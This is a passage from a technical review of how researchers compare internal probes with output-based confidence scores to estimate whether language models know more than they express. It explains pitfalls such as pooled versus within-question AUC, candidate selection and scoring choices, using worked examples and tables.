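A second task tested whether this procedure would find a gap wherever it was applied. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate states where the ant ends up. The false positions are the true endpoints of other problems in the same group, so a position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. A probe that saw only the candidate scored 0.500. The 0.6-billion model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little for either to detect.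 On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

That last gap, 0.118 before rounding, is larger than the one on the logic items, although the model is far worse at the task. It also comes closer to real concealment. Assuming the bell curves above, an AUC of 0.587 means that the best threshold would raise the margin's accuracy only to about 0.56. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on the maze, with a margin AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised the margin's accuracy from 0.525 to 0.709.

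These results come from synthetic English tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues didn't test whether the same order of scores holds on natural questions with noisy labels. A yes-or-no check of a supplied conclusion also doesn't show what happens when a model has to write its own answer, which they examined in a separate experiment. Their logic probe also picks up some signal from the wording of the conclusion alone. The threshold offset may mainly affect small models. Before instruction tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

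Other matched comparisons show larger gaps. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe's AUC with that of the model's own probability of YES on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The probe's AUC was higher in all 15 combinations of three models and five difficulty levels, by 0.021 to 0.188. The study gives no confidence intervals for individual levels, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but the probe would be very unlikely to score higher every time if there were no real difference.

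In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the gap is larger still. On three models, the probe detected whether an error had gone into the model's input with an AUC between 0.985 and 0.994, while the best surface signal reached between 0.574 and 0.622. No choice of threshold could close that gap. But when the study tested whether the probe predicted that the error would lead the model to a wrong final answer, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is chance. The large gap applies only to detecting the error, and it would be a mistake to report it as a gap in knowing which answers will be wrong.

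### Easy questions and right answers

Comparing two AUCs can still be a poor way to test whether a model knows which answer is right. The usual AUC, called pooled AUC, also counts pairs of answers to different questions, such as Paris and Sydney in the earlier example. Within-question AUC leaves those pairs out.

Suppose a scoring method rates four candidate answers to each of two questions. Three of the answers to question 1 are correct, and all four get 0.9. One of the answers to question 2 is correct, and all four get 0.1.

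| Pairs of one correct and one wrong answer | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both from question 1 (tied at 0.9) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both from question 2 (tied at 0.1) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Correct from question 1, wrong from question 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Correct from question 2, wrong from question 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

Pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Within each question it is 0.5, since every pair is a tie. The score reflects only that question 1 is easier, but the pooled AUC makes it seem that the score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

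Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

pooled AUC = λ × within-question AUC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUC

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from a single question. In the example λ is 6/16 and the between-question AUC is 9/10, so the pooled value is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.75. With only two questions, λ is large. If a dataset has n questions, each with the same number of correct and wrong answers as the next, λ is 1/n, and with 1,000 questions 99.9% of the pairs compare answers to different questions. If the dataset has only one answer per question, λ is 0 and pooled AUC contains no information at all about choosing between answers to the same question.

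Pooling can also reverse the order of two scores. For the same eight answers, a second score could give question 1's correct answers 0.5 and its wrong answer 0.2, and question 2's correct answer 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.6. Every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong answer to its own question, so within-question AUC is 1. But question 1's correct answers score lower than question 2's wrong ones in all nine pairs, so pooled AUC is 7/16, or 0.44. If the first score were internal and the second external, the hidden-knowledge gap would be +0.31 in pooled AUC and −0.50 within questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) raises the same problem for test sets that mix easy and hard parts, and for that reason does not use pooled AUC as its main result.

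Comparing a probe with P(a|q) carries this risk. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1, so a correct answer that shares probability with several other phrasings gets a low value, whatever the model knows. Training pushes a probe towards scores that mean the same thing on every question. Pooling answers across questions can then put the probe ahead even if both scores rank the candidates for each question equally well.

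### Measured differences

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found a practical case where the distinction matters. They sampled up to 30 responses to each question and chose the answer by a vote, with weights based on each response's confidence score. For this to help, the score has to separate right from wrong responses to the same question. They give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, where every answer to an easy question is scored 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, since answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, but it is useless for voting because all responses to a question get the same weight. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its pooled AUC would be 0.95.

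The comparison covers four output-based scores over nine models and four datasets. Calibration error is the average distance between the confidence and the actual share of correct answers, so lower is better. Within-question discrimination is computed like K, but it counts the pairs from all questions together instead of averaging over questions. The last column gives the reduction in the number of responses the weighted vote needed to match an ordinary majority vote at ten responses per question.

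| Score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful, and ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings. With only four methods, though, two unrelated orderings would match completely one time in 24. Calibration also differs from pooled AUC, so the table doesn't show how far apart pooled and within-question AUC are. It does show that a score can look excellent across questions and be barely better than guessing within them.

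Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured ranking both within and between questions in mathematics and science. Their main score is the logit gap between the model's top token and its twentieth choice, averaged over a response. Within questions, its AUC averaged 0.615 over five models. Between questions, they compared pairs with different success rates, and the question the model got right more often had the higher average score in 0.740 of them. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the two figures were 0.529 and 0.668.

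Part of that difference arises because the two measures include different questions. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes no pairs to the within-question AUC but still counts in the comparison between questions. When Zhou and colleagues used the same questions for both, the between-question figure fell to 0.666, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference ran from −0.007 to 0.112. The order reversed on one of their three datasets.

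Bulut reproduced a published result in which a probe on a model's hidden states predicts, from the first four tokens of reasoning, whether the final answer will be right. Using 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, he obtained a pooled AUC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within problems, the same probe's AUC was 0.496, about chance, based on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. A predictor that used only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem had a pooled AUC of 0.981. The probe had mostly learned to tell hard problems from easy ones.

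*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Predictors based on an agent's progress had pooled AUCs of 0.732 to 0.752 and within-task AUCs of 0.498 to 0.542. Task difficulty alone gave 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

A probe can pick up question difficulty from its training data. If researchers train it on answers the model generated, the correct ones come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones mostly from questions it doesn't, so the probe can do well just by recognising which questions the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this by training mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one drawn by sampling the same model more randomly. They didn't test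 how much difference this made. But K only counts pairs of answers to the same question, so recognising known questions would not have raised a probe's K in their results.

Balancing the candidates also removes the shortcut. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, every set of premises comes with exactly one valid and one invalid conclusion. A score that depends only on the premises would therefore have a pooled AUC of exactly 0.5, so difficulty can't explain the probe's 0.964. Pooling could still affect the gap of 0.076 if the model leans towards YES more strongly for some topics than for others, because such shifts lower the margin's pooled AUC without changing which of the two conclusions gets the higher margin. Counting how often each score ranks the valid conclusion of a pair above the invalid one would settle this, and it needs no new data.

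Within-question comparisons have their own confounds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe whose pooled AUC of 0.683 was no better than the 0.681 from output probabilities and features of the question, but which scored the correct answer higher in 74% of within-question pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the correct response committed to its answer later than the incorrect one in 78%. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where the correct response committed later and on only 52% of the others, so much of what it detected may have been how late the model committed to an answer, which is visible in the text.

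## Using the same questions and the same candidate answers

A probe's accuracy and a model's accuracy can come from different tests even when both are percentages on the same benchmark. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported "a full 40% difference" between the two for Meta's LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The accepted answer to one question is that scholars thought the Earth was round.

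### Judging an answer and writing one

To measure probe accuracy, Li and colleagues used the answers that come with TruthfulQA, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false ones per question, for a total of 5,918 question–answer pairs. They trained one probe for each attention head (each layer has many heads working in parallel) to classify the supplied answer as true or false. The best probe, on the 18th head of layer 14, correctly classified 83.3% of the pairs kept out of training.

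To test generation accuracy, the model received only the question and wrote an answer by greedy decoding. Two versions of GPT-3, fine-tuned for this benchmark, judged whether the answer was true and whether it was informative. LLaMA 7B answered 31.6% of the questions truthfully. A model could score 100% on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" every time, so the benchmark's main measure multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. On that measure LLaMA 7B scored 30.5%.

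These figures are about 52 points apart, not 40, so the reported difference must come from some other calculation. But neither difference would measure hidden knowledge. The probe receives an answer and chooses between two verdicts, so a random guess would be right half the time. The model has to come up with the answer itself, and a random guess from everything it could write would almost never be right.

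We can estimate how much of a gap the change of task could produce by giving one score both jobs. Assume, as for the YES–NO margin in the previous section, that the scores of true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 83.3% then puts the centres of the curves 1.93 standard deviations apart. Now suppose a model answers each question by picking the highest-scoring candidate out of one true answer and n false ones. The true answer wins with probability

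∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + 1.93)ⁿ dz

Here z is the true answer's distance from the centre of its own curve, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(z + 1.93) is the chance that one false answer scores lower. That last term is raised to the power n because all n false answers have to score lower.

| Task for the same score | Share right |
|---|---|
| Judge one supplied answer as true or false | 83% |
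| Pick the true answer over 1 false one | 91% |
| Pick the true answer over 4 false ones | 77% |
| Pick the true answer over 99 false ones | 30% |

The same score is 53 points lower in the last row than in the first. The choice of 99 false answers is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many compete when a model writes freely, and real scores don't follow perfect bell curves. Still, a difference as large as the one on TruthfulQA could arise without any hidden knowledge.

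The gap may not have arisen that way, though. Li and colleagues also ran the benchmark's multiple-choice test, which ranks the supplied answers by P(a|q) and counts a question as correct if the true answer comes first. LLaMA 7B got 25.7%. With four false answers per question, roughly the number TruthfulQA supplies, the idealised score in the table gets 77%, about 50 points more on the same task. Finding the probe's real score would require using it to rank the same answers, but there is probably a gap between this probe and P(a|q) on these questions.

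The study's main experiment shows more directly that ranking answers and writing them are different abilities. While the model writes, the researchers add a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads, which pushes the hidden states in the direction associated with true answers. They tested this on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Model | True free answers | True and informative | Multiple choice |
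|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca with the added vector | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna with the added vector | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

The share of true free answers rose by 33 or 34 points in both models, while multiple-choice accuracy rose by 4 to 6. A researcher who subtracted generation accuracy from probe accuracy would therefore conclude that the intervention had closed most of the gap, while one who compared rankings of the supplied answers would see little change. For Vicuna, about a third of the rise in truthfulness disappears when uninformative replies lose credit, as the first two columns show.

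Generation accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues prompted LLaMA 7B with worked examples from 5% of the questions, its share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.5%. That would narrow the gap to the probe's 83.3% from 52 points to 34, with no change to the model or the probe.

### Questions that mislead the model

Even when both scores judge the same supplied answers and both results are AUCs, the choice of questions can decide whether a gap appears. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), FEVER (factual claims) and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions). They used P(True) as the external score, with the same prompt template throughout.

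Their internal score is even simpler than a linear probe. They reduce the hidden states to a few dimensions that vary with correctness, then compute the average point (centroid) of the correct answers and of the incorrect answers. A new answer scores high if it lies closer to the centroid of the correct answers than to that of the incorrect ones. In their tests on nine models, this score's AUC was within 0.02 of a trained probe's.

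| Dataset | P(True) AUC | Internal AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 | 0.452 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.015 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 | −0.011 |

P(True) works for this model on the other three datasets, so a faulty prompt doesn't explain its failure on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the benchmark's design. Its questions target false beliefs that a model picks up from human writing and asserts confidently, so a score based on the output's confidence rates the wrong answer higher. They describe that confidence as anti-correlated with correctness on this benchmark. But with 500 items, an AUC of 0.477 is within sampling error of 0.5, so P(True) seems to be uninformative on these questions rather than misleading.

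Elsewhere in the same paper, P(True) has an AUC of 0.64 for this model on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.94 for a trained probe. This gap of 0.30 is a third smaller, but still about ten times the largest gap on the other datasets.

Mixing datasets could produce almost any gap between these values. If a benchmark were half TruthfulQA and half SciQ, averaging the two AUCs would give a gap of 0.23. With one part TruthfulQA to nine parts SciQ, the gap would be 0.06, even though the model and both scores are the same. An average gap over "factual questions" therefore means little unless the reader knows how many of the questions were chosen because models or people get them wrong.

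TruthfulQA is a reasonable dataset for testing whether a model's hidden states separate popular falsehoods from the truth, and here they do. But its gap between internal and external scores shouldn't be assumed to hold for ordinary questions. The standard datasets can leave too little room for a gap. When P(True) reaches an AUC of 0.952, an internal score can beat it by at most 0.048, so a tie at that level is little evidence about whether a gap would appear on harder questions. Questions on which the external score has an AUC of, say, 0.6 to 0.8 leave room for a gap without guaranteeing one.

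Even this comparison doesn't use exactly the same questions for both scores. The internal AUCs are identical to those of a separate run in the paper, which used 817 items for TruthfulQA, 600 for SciQ, 300 for FEVER and 600 for CommonsenseQA, while the P(True) run used 500 per dataset. This hardly matters for a gap of 0.45, but it could matter for differences of 0.011 to 0.032, which is another reason to treat the last three rows as ties.

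For each dataset, the internal score also had the advantage of training on labelled answers from that dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and applied it to the others, its AUC for Qwen2-7B was 0.676 on SciQ, 0.720 on FEVER and 0.682 on CommonsenseQA. P(True), with no training, scored 0.21 to 0.28 higher. So the near-ties in the table hold for an internal score trained on the same dataset, but one trained on a different dataset falls behind P(True).

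### Testing only where the output failed

Looking only at the questions that the model answered wrongly is a problem because it selects questions by the external result and not the internal one. A researcher might want to do this because finding the right answer in the hidden states for those questions seems to be the purest form of hidden knowledge.

The 4-billion-parameter model in the logic test of Villuri and colleagues gave wrong verdicts on 82 of 1,200 items. A probe trained on other proof structures gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of those 82, or 52 items. That sounds like a large store of concealed knowledge. But the probe's accuracy over all 1,200 items was 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%. These percentages fix every cell of the full table:

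| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,088 | 52 | 1,140 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 1,118 | 82 | 1,200 |

The probe corrects 52 errors and introduces 30 new ones. Its net gain is 22 items, or 1.8 percentage points. In general,

net gain = e · r − (1 − e) · b

where e is the model's error rate, r is the share of its errors that the probe corrects, and b is the share of its right answers that the probe spoils. Here e is 0.068, r is 0.634 and b is only 0.027. But b applies to nearly 14 times as many items as r does, so a small rate of spoiling takes back more than half of what the corrections gained.

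The same kind of selection could make the output seem to contain knowledge that the hidden states lack. The model correctly answered 30 of the 60 questions the probe got wrong. A researcher who tested only on those 60 questions would report that the output corrects 50% of the probe's mistakes.

Comparing scores only on the model's errors severely distorts AUC. If the model answers YES exactly when its YES–NO margin is positive, then among the items it gets wrong, every valid conclusion has a negative margin and every invalid one has a positive margin. The margin's AUC on those items must be 0, although it is 0.979 over all 1,200 items. The probe's AUC on the 82 errors was 0.771, so the gap between the probe and the margin would be 0.771 on the errors, compared with 0.010 on the full set.

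A coin flip would also "recover" about 41 of the 82 errors, since a verdict has only two options and the model's was wrong. The probe recovers 52, so it has some information that the verdict lacks. There is still a small net gain after subtracting the 30 answers it spoiled. Villuri and colleagues treat the recovery rate as evidence that a small gap remains at this size, and they print the overall accuracies beside it, which lets a reader work out the table. Without those accuracies, a recovery rate could describe a probe that is better than the model, equal to it or much worse.

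Nobody can get the 52 corrections without the 30 new errors unless they know in advance which items the model gets wrong. If another signal flagged likely errors, the probe could be used on only those items, but part of the improvement would then come from that signal, so the comparison would need to include it.

Filters that remove questions can have a milder version of this effect. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct. They mention the alternative of keeping these questions and setting K to 1 for every score. Suppose the best external K on the remaining questions is 0.60 and the internal K is 0.84, a relative gap of 40%. With the dropped questions counted as 1, the scores become 0.63 and 0.85, and the relative gap falls to 35%. Dropping the questions keeps the two scores matched, since both lose the same ones, but the gap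 then describes only the questions the model got wrong at least once.

### Changing the candidates for one question

The Volvo B58 question shows how much the comparison depends on the candidate set. In the next table, every published score stays the same and only the answers included in the set change.

| Candidates | P(a\|q) | Normalised P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
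| All six | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Without "Volvo Buses" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Without "Volvo" | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Without "BMW" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Without "BMW Group" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "Volvo" and "BMW" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe has a K of 1 in every row, so all the variation comes from the external scores. Removing "Volvo Buses" changes which external score is best. P(a|q) had ranked that answer last, so its K doubles without it and overtakes that of P(True), which had rated it highest among the correct answers. The model never sampled "Volvo Buses", so a researcher who used only sampled answers would get the second row.

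The last two rows are tests with one correct and one incorrect answer. Many datasets have this form, including the pairs Cho and colleagues used. Gekhman and colleagues note that all their methods would give a similar ranking if "Volvo" and "BMW engines" were the only candidates. With "BMW" in place of "BMW engines", every external score fails. Using the best external score for each pair, the gap is 0 for six of the eight possible pairs and 1 for the other two. One pair per question can give a good estimate of an average over thousands of questions, but only if the researcher picks the incorrect answers by a fixed rule that they would defend.

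A larger set of candidates is not automatically better, because easy pairs can outnumber the mistakes and shrink the gap. Suppose we add 96 unrelated companies to the original six, and P(True) and the probe both rank all of them below the two correct answers. P(True) still misorders the same three pairs, but now out of 200, so its K is 197/200, or 0.985, and the gap is 0.015. Sampling candidates from the model guards against filling the set with easy pairs.

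Sampling has its own bias, however. A wrong answer enters the set because the model gives it a fairly high P(a|q), while a wrong answer that would fool the probe enters only if the model also happens to produce it. The set is therefore selected to be hard for P(a|q) but not for the probe. A researcher could test whether this matters by searching a long list of real companies for wrong answers that the probe scores highly, adding them to the set, and recomputing K for every score. If the gap remained, the choice of candidates would be a much less likely explanation for it.

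The candidates also differ between models, because Llama, Mistral and Gemma each ranked their own sampled answers. The comparison is therefore matched within each model but not between models. The different candidates could explain part of the difference between Llama's relative gap of 14% and Gemma's 57%. Combining the candidates and scoring them all with each model would remove this problem. It would take more passes through the models but use the same labels.

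For a very small number of questions, the models also wrote a correct answer followed by unnecessary text, as in "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context." Each variant of the extra text creates a new correct candidate, which has a very low P(a|q) because it is long. One could remove such answers with a length limit, or keep them and require every score to rank them above the wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues kept them after checking that the choice did not affect their findings.

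### When no correct answer turned up

If all 1,000 answers sampled from a model are wrong, there are no correct–incorrect pairs, and K is zero divided by zero. This happened for 56% of the questions. In the main results, adding the gold answers solves the problem. To see what this addition changed, Gekhman and colleagues also ran a comparison using only the sampled answers, in which they set K to 0 for questions with no correct candidate.

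That rule lowers the whole scale. A perfect score gets a K of 1 on only 44% of the questions, so its average can't exceed 0.44. A random score gets 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.22. Adding the gold answer restores the usual range, with 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a random one. A K of 0.40 would be close to the maximum under the first rule but worse than guessing once the gold answer is added.

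The ceiling also varies by model. Gekhman and colleagues report that a perfect selector would find a right answer among the samples for 44.2% of questions with Llama, 38.9% with Mistral and 49.8% with Gemma. These are the shares of questions with at least one correct sample. Even if each model's scoring method ranked answers perfectly, the sampled-only K would be about 0.11 higher for Gemma than for Mistral. That difference would reflect how often each model generates a right answer, while K is supposed to measure how well the method ranks answers.

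A third option is to drop the questions that have no correct sample. The three rules can give very different gaps from the same scores. Suppose that on the 44% of questions with a correct sample, the internal K is 0.90 and the external K is 0.80. On the other 56%, once the gold answer is in the set, suppose they are 0.80 and 0.50. (These values are invented.)

| Rule for questions with no correct sample | Internal K | External K | Gap |
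|---|---|---|---|
| Set K to 0 | 0.396 | 0.352 | 0.044 |
| Drop the questions | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Add the gold answer | 0.844 | 0.632 | 0.212 |

Setting K to 0 shrinks the gap because more than half the questions contribute a tie at zero. Dropping those questions limits the result to facts the model can at least sometimes produce. Adding the gold answer includes facts the model never produces, where one would expect the external score to do worst, and so gives the largest gap in this example. All three are matched comparisons because both scores are computed on the same sets. However, they measure different things, so a reader needs to know which rule was used for a published K.

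The zero rule can also make a score appear to improve. After Gekhman and colleagues added the gold answers, the average K of P(a|q) rose for every model and relation, which is surprising because the models almost never generate those answers. But in 97% of the cases where K rose, the set had contained no correct answer before, so the rule had set K to 0. K would then rise if the gold answer outscored even one incorrect answer. On the Volvo question, where the model had already sampled a correct answer, adding the gold answer halved the K of P(a|q), from 0.75 to 0.375.

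### Answers the model never gave

Adding the gold answer is a reasonable fix, but it affects the external scores differently. An answer with probability p is missing from 1,000 independent samples with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 37% for p = 0.001, 0.7% for p = 0.005, and about 4 in 100,000 for p = 0.01. So an answer that has to be added by hand almost certainly has a P(a|q) below 0.005. P(a|q) will rank it below the wrong answers that the model sampled many times, because a low P(a|q) is the reason it was missing. It can still rank above wrong answers that were sampled once by chance, so P(a|q) orders some pairs correctly.

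The effect is clearest in K*, the strict version of K. For P(a|q), adding the gold answer lowered average K* in seven of the twelve settings and raised it in none. K* drops when the model had sampled the correct answer in another wording and ranked it first, but ranks the gold wording last. For the probe, adding the gold answer raised average K* in all twelve settings.

In 9% of questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues consider this an extreme form of hidden knowledge. They then applied a stricter test, which required that no sample contained a correct answer in any wording, that P(a|q) for the gold answer was below 0.01, and that K* was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions. The researchers compare this to the "tip of the tongue" state, in which a person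 can't recall a word they would recognise at once.

The handicap on P(a|q) doesn't explain this striking result, because the probe's ranking doesn't depend on P(a|q) being low. The probe is also unlikely to be spotting the added answer as the only candidate the model didn't write. Its incorrect training examples came from more random sampling than its correct ones, so if it learned anything about likelihood, it learned to prefer likely answers, which would count against the added ones. Some of the 7.2% may be luck, because with only a few wrong candidates, a random score would sometimes put the gold answer first.

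The 7.2% is a share of all questions. The model sampled no correct answer for 56% of questions, and the probe recognised the gold answer perfectly in about one in eight of those. For the other seven in eight, the probe scored at least one wrong answer as high as the gold answer or higher.

The same effect appears when the probe has to choose an answer. Averaged over the three models, it was right on 23.7% of the questions when it picked from the sampled answers alone. This rose to 32.0% when the gold answer was added to the set if the model had not sampled it.

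| Model | Probe, sampled answers only | Probe, gold answer added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 34.5% | 9.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22.0% | 33.9% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.7% | 27.6% | 3.9 points |

Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra accuracy as inaccessible, since nobody can add the gold answer without already having it, and see it as a reason to look for better ways of generating varied candidates. The second column does not show the accuracy a probe could reach on these questions in practice, because the hardest step, proposing the right name, was done using the answer key.

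The probe scores a gold answer it is given, while P(a|q) measures how likely the model is to write that answer. P(True) also scores a given answer, so in this respect it is the fairer comparison for the probe. On the Volvo question, P(True) scored "Volvo Buses" level with the top candidate, although the model never wrote it. An output-based score can therefore sometimes identify an answer that the model doesn't generate, and in those cases the knowledge isn't hidden from the output. For this analysis, Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with P(a|q), not P(True). To learn how much of the 9% only hidden states can reveal, one would give the probe and P(True) the same candidates and count the questions on which only the probe ranks the added answer first. One would then compare that count with the number of questions on which only P(True) does.

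## Choosing the output score that stands for expressed knowledge

On the Volvo question, with the same model, probe and six candidates, the gap in K is 0.75 when the external score is the length-normalised probability, 0.625 when it is P(a|q) and 0.375 when it is P(True). Any claim that a model knows more than it expresses therefore depends on which output is used to measure expression, and each output has its own distortions.

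### One answer or many samples

The greedy answer is the most familiar choice because it is close to what a user sees, but it gives no information about how the model would rank the alternatives. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with other ways of picking an answer. These are the average accuracies over their three models:

| How the answer is picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 samples at random | 13.3% |
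| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| The most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest P(a\|q) | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |

The probe is 2.5 points ahead of the greedy answer, but picking by P(a|q) recovers 1.1 of those points.

Repeated sampling gives a finer measure. The share of samples that contain an answer estimates how often the model produces it, and if a judge groups different wordings, the share covers all of them. But sampling distinguishes poorly between rare answers. Two answers that never appear in 1,000 samples both score zero, even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

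Some researchers ask instead whether any of k samples is right, a measure called pass@k. If the model gives a right answer with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, one sample is right 2% of the time, but at least one of 100 samples is right 87% of the time. A model that knew only a list of 50 plausible names and drew from it at random would do equally well. Pass@k therefore counts lucky guesses as expressed knowledge and leaves out the step of choosing the right sample. Gekhman and colleagues also note that some of the right answers their perfect selector found may be guesses.

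### Several wordings share one probability

P(a|q) avoids sampling noise, but it is the probability of one exact string, and every valid wording takes probability from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem and illustrated it with a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is right but isn't an option, and leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than the wrong option "Puddle". In another of their examples, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

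K is especially sensitive to this because every correct wording in the candidate set has to outrank every wrong answer. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, a bar closed because "it was 3 AM" or because "it was 3:30AM". The two explanations are about equally good, but GPT-3 gave them log probabilities of about −16 and −20, which makes the first string about 55 times as likely as the second if the logarithms are natural.

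Their correction divides out how common the string is in general:

corrected score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | generic prompt)

For the bath question, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. P(a|q) is five times higher for "Puddle", but dividing by the generic-prompt probability gives "Whirlpool bath" a corrected score of 200 and "Puddle" a score of 10. The corrected score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. Researchers call it a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is an external score because it needs only output probabilities.

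Length normalisation may roughly make the same correction. Holtzman and colleagues point out that tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so an answer with more tokens is usually a rarer string. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens partly compensates for this rarity. It can also favour a longer wrong answer, as in the "BMW Group" example.

None of the three scores is best everywhere. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests:

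| Test | P(a\|q) | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |

Replacing P(a|q) with the PMI score adds 24.8 points on OpenBookQA, and length normalisation adds 19.6 on HellaSwag. A probe that beat P(a|q) by 15 points on either test would seem to reveal hidden knowledge, but another score calculated from the same output probabilities would beat the probe. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include PMI among their external scores, so we don't know how it would have done on their questions.

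Holtzman and colleagues also tried to confirm that competition between wordings lowers the accuracy of P(a|q). They reversed COPA, a test that asks which of two options is the cause or the effect of an event, by scoring the event after each option instead of each option after the event. The model then scores the same string both times, so no wording can take probability from another, and all three scores give identical choices. If competition had been lowering P(a|q)'s accuracy, it should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason P(a|q) trails the PMI score, but these results give that conclusion limited support. The reversed sentences may read less naturally, which would hide some of the gain.

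Competition also can't explain every wrong ranking. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't change which candidate wins if all the strings outside the candidate set together have less probability than the top candidate's lead over the second. On the Volvo question, "BMW" has a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, a lead of 0.749. The six candidates' probabilities add up to about 0.774, which leaves about 0.226 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to other ways of saying "Volvo", "BMW" would still be far ahead.

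Competition between wordings does affect the lower ranks. "Volvo Buses" has almost no probability of its own, but if we give both correct wordings their combined probability of 0.012, they outrank every wrong answer except "BMW". K for P(a|q) then rises from 0.375 to 0.75, which is higher than for P(True). But combining only the correct wordings uses the answer key to favor the correct answers. "BMW" and "BMW Group" also name the same company, and if we combine their probabilities too, both score 0.762 and K falls to 0.50. A fair version has to group wrong answers by meaning as carefully as right ones, but the judge in this study only compared each answer with the gold answer.

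### Producing an answer and judging one

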